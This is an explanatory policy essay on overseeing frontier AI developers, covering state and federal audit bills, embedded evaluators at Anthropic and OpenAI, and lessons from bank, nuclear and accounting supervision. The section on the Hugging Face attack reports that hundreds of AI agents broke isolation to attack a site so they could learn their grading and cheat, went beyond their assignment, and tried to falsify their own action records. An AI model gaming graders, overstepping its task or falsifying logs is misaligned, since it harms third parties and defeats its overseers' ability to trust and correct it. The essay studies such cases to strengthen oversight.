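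Europe already oversees medical devices in a similar way. Governments designate private firms called notified bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay one to certify their products. For years, the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP hid its use of this silicone until French government inspectors uncovered it in 2010. The EU later tightened its supervision of notified bodies and required them to make unannounced visits.

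### Audit duties in state and federal bills

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier developers to hire auditors. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois law, SB 315, and similar laws in California and New York.

California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, is closer to a regulatory market. The attorney general would designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer with a certificate could use it as a defence if someone sued over an injury. This defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also means that an organisation that rarely refuses a certificate will attract the most clients. AB 1405, another bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, let the public report their misconduct, and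 forbid audit firms from stopping employees from taking concerns to the authorities.

The Great American AI Act, drafted in Congress in June, would have required twice-yearly audits by independent verification organisations (IVOs) and protected the IVOs from some lawsuits. Under the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, a yearly auditor checks whether a developer complies with its duties and its own safety framework. An IVO continuously assesses whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. A company that fully complies with a weak framework could pass the yearly audit, but a competent IVO should object to the framework.

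The IVO system would work as follows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan and, on the last step, Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea and campaigns for it:

1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department's new AI office for a licence and proposes how it would assess developers.
2. Each very large developer retains a licensed IVO. The developer picks the IVO, so it has some influence over who will judge it.
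3. The IVO can see unredacted documents, records and assessments at any time. It may hire specialists for part of the work but remains responsible for all of it.
4. It assesses whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
5. It reports its conclusions, and the law forbids it to misrepresent anything material.
6. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers an emergency order.
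7. If the IVO's work does not hold up, the government can revoke its licence.

The system has a gap between the fifth step and the sixth. Suppose an IVO finds serious weaknesses in a developer's monitoring, but no disaster is imminent. The emergency power does not apply, and the developer may dispute the finding instead of fixing them. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

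Regulators may also find it hard to revoke an assessor's licence. If only three organisations qualify and one of them assesses two developers, removing it leaves both developers without an assessor. Officials may then tolerate poor work while the market stays small.

### What resident inspectors and bank supervisors do

An auditor examines a company at set times and reports its findings, while a supervisor follows the company continuously, chooses what to look into, and can demand records that no standard report contains. Supervision costs far more, so governments mostly reserve it for a few companies whose failure would be very expensive.

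AI has some of the features that justify the expense. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it. The agents set up their main communication channel on 8 July and attacked on 11 July, so a yearly audit would have caught this only by luck.

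The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has stationed *resident inspectors* at them since the late 1970s. It usually assigns at least two full-time inspectors to each site. The plant must give them an office and the same immediate access its employees have. The inspectors watch daily operations and call in specialists when something looks wrong. The NRC normally reassigns them within seven years so that they do not become too attached to the people they inspect.

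On-site inspectors still missed severe damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been worried about cracks there, but the agency had let the owner delay an inspection by several weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision.

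Large banks have bigger teams of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important American bank holding companies. Banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors can attend internal meetings and question staff. Some American examiners work permanently inside the bank, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so the right to information seems to matter more than working inside the bank.

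Close contact over many years can lead supervisors to adopt the bank's point of view. Agencies therefore rotate them, often every five years, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Agencies also compare how several banks handle the same problem, which can reveal that one supervisory team has become too lenient.

A drawback of rotation is that a new team knows less about the bank. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its investment office in London. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors in New York had recommended examining that office years earlier but never did so, and that staff turnover had since weakened their knowledge of the bank.

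Supervisors have also failed to act on problems they knew about. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend the same month. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss regulator had warned about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. In both cases, acting sooner on what supervisors already knew would have helped more than gathering more information.

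### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. Each company should have several evaluators, who should be free to make their disagreements public.

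Anthropic has kept much of its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

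Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators in the middle tier of Anthropic's scheme see less but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so Accenture appears not to meet the Forum's condition on other business.

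OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
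- Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

They will see unreleased models, source code and training data, much more than most outside testers have had. But Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, says Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale.

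Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee with bad news would know that Apollo might need the company's confirmation to publish it, which could discourage the conversations that help evaluators most.

| | Supervisors at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
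|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 15 to 20 people (2014) | 6 people | 6 people |
| Duration | Continuous | Anthropic has promised permanent access | 4 months |
| Contact with staff | Can question any employee | Open, except on excluded subjects | Approved staff, and others through OpenAI |
| Publication | Findings mostly stay confidential | Yes, with limited redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
| Power to stop an activity | Yes, through their agency | None | None |

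Assessors at OpenAI can ask to speak to additional employees. The company says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators before the company dismissed him and two other safety employees, called the commitment an "awkward overpromise".

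Even at Anthropic, there are few evaluators for the amount of work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a manager at the security company Suzu Labs said that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the evaluators' lack of powers the larger problem. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank's goodwill for their pay. They can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and their agency can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Anthropic's evaluators can publish, which most bank supervisors cannot, but they have no other recourse if the company ignores what they publish.

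### What outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence of what outsiders can achieve inside a developer predates these programmes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing to investigate and about six weeks after the attack.

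The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models were involved, what their instructions were, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

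The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated over several days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how an automatic system would grade them, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records but no large ones that succeeded.

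The investigation was planned for two days, but the extra visits let the investigators check how complete OpenAI's records were. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel.

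They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the main model, which the company said it had shut down and locked away. Their terms also excluded the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs, and how the behaviour arose in training. They could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general claims the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

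The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Many of the 1,300 records contained several million tokens, but even at one million each, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 working years. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out.

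OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though not its substantive conclusions. Investigators who can enter only by invitation will probably always feel some of this pressure. Aviation accident investigators do not need an airline's permission to investigate, and a law could give AI investigators the same right after a serious incident.

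People inside a company can still fail to recognise a problem in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the UN panel, report that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its significance until July. An embedded evaluator might have taken the activity more seriously, or might have missed its significance too.

### Whether auditors solve the shortage of experts

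Outside evaluators can find faults that developers have missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR got a similar result at Anthropic in March.

Few people do this work. In 2026 one organization, METR, investigated OpenAI's incident, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested both companies' models and monitoring, and placed evaluators in both. Giving each of five developers a team the size of a large bank's would take 75 to 100 specialists, while UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff in total. At first, private auditors would probably recruit many of their people from public testing institutes.

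Working for several developers creates further problems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' design partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR's team there cannot share what it learns, even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI, counts Anthropic among its investors. A small stake may do no harm, but evaluators with no connection to any developer are hard to find. Evaluators with access to several companies are also attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

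Auditors can lose their independence when the company under review pays them. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and the firm approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its assessments. It did accept about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation, which Kevin Frazier criticised in Broadband Breakfast. The larger concern is that OpenAI could have limited how much analysis the investigators did. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, so it did not need OpenAI's money, but a national system of audits cannot count on donations.

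There is good experimental evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors makes them more honest. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required pollution audits. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams recheck some readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

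Most of this could work for AI. A regulator could assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a common fund. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a fund, with contributions from all participating developers and management by an independent body. At $400,000 per specialist, the 75 to 100 people in bank-sized teams would cost $30 million to $40 million a year. Random assignment would need limits, because a biosecurity group cannot assess everything, and if the auditor changed every year, each new one would spend much of its time learning how the company works. Assignments of three to five years would be a reasonable compromise.

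The rechecks are harder to copy, because a second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure a catastrophic risk to check an auditor's work. A regulator could have a second IVO repeat part of an assessment, or plant known faults in a developer's monitoring to see whether the IVO finds them. It could also require IVOs to examine specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, such as that training did not encourage a model to undermine its overseers. It is easier for an official to check whether the evidence addresses a claim like that than to judge whether a general opinion about safety is sound. The regulator should help choose the claims, since a developer choosing alone would avoid the awkward ones.

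Accounting shows how much expertise governments may still need when they rely on outside auditors. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but accountants have had far longer to agree on standards than AI evaluators have. Without its own inspectors, a government would know little about the quality of the work done by the auditors it licensed.

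Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal, for example, that developers tend to switch to whichever IVO requires the least. They would not replace routine inspection, because a yearly report on the whole market may miss a careless assessment.

Auditors who report a danger also need protection. A developer might sue an IVO that refers its model to the government, or replace that IVO with a more agreeable one. The law could protect referrals made in good faith and require the regulator's consent before a developer ends an IVO's contract. The June draft's protection from lawsuits may have been meant for such cases, but if it also covered careless approvals, victims could not hold a negligent IVO responsible. An IVO's employees need protection too,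 because an IVO that depends on one large client may not want to hear that the client's model is dangerous. Employees should be able to take a warning directly to the Commerce Department. Someone there must be able to assess it, but the bill gives the new office no money to hire that person.
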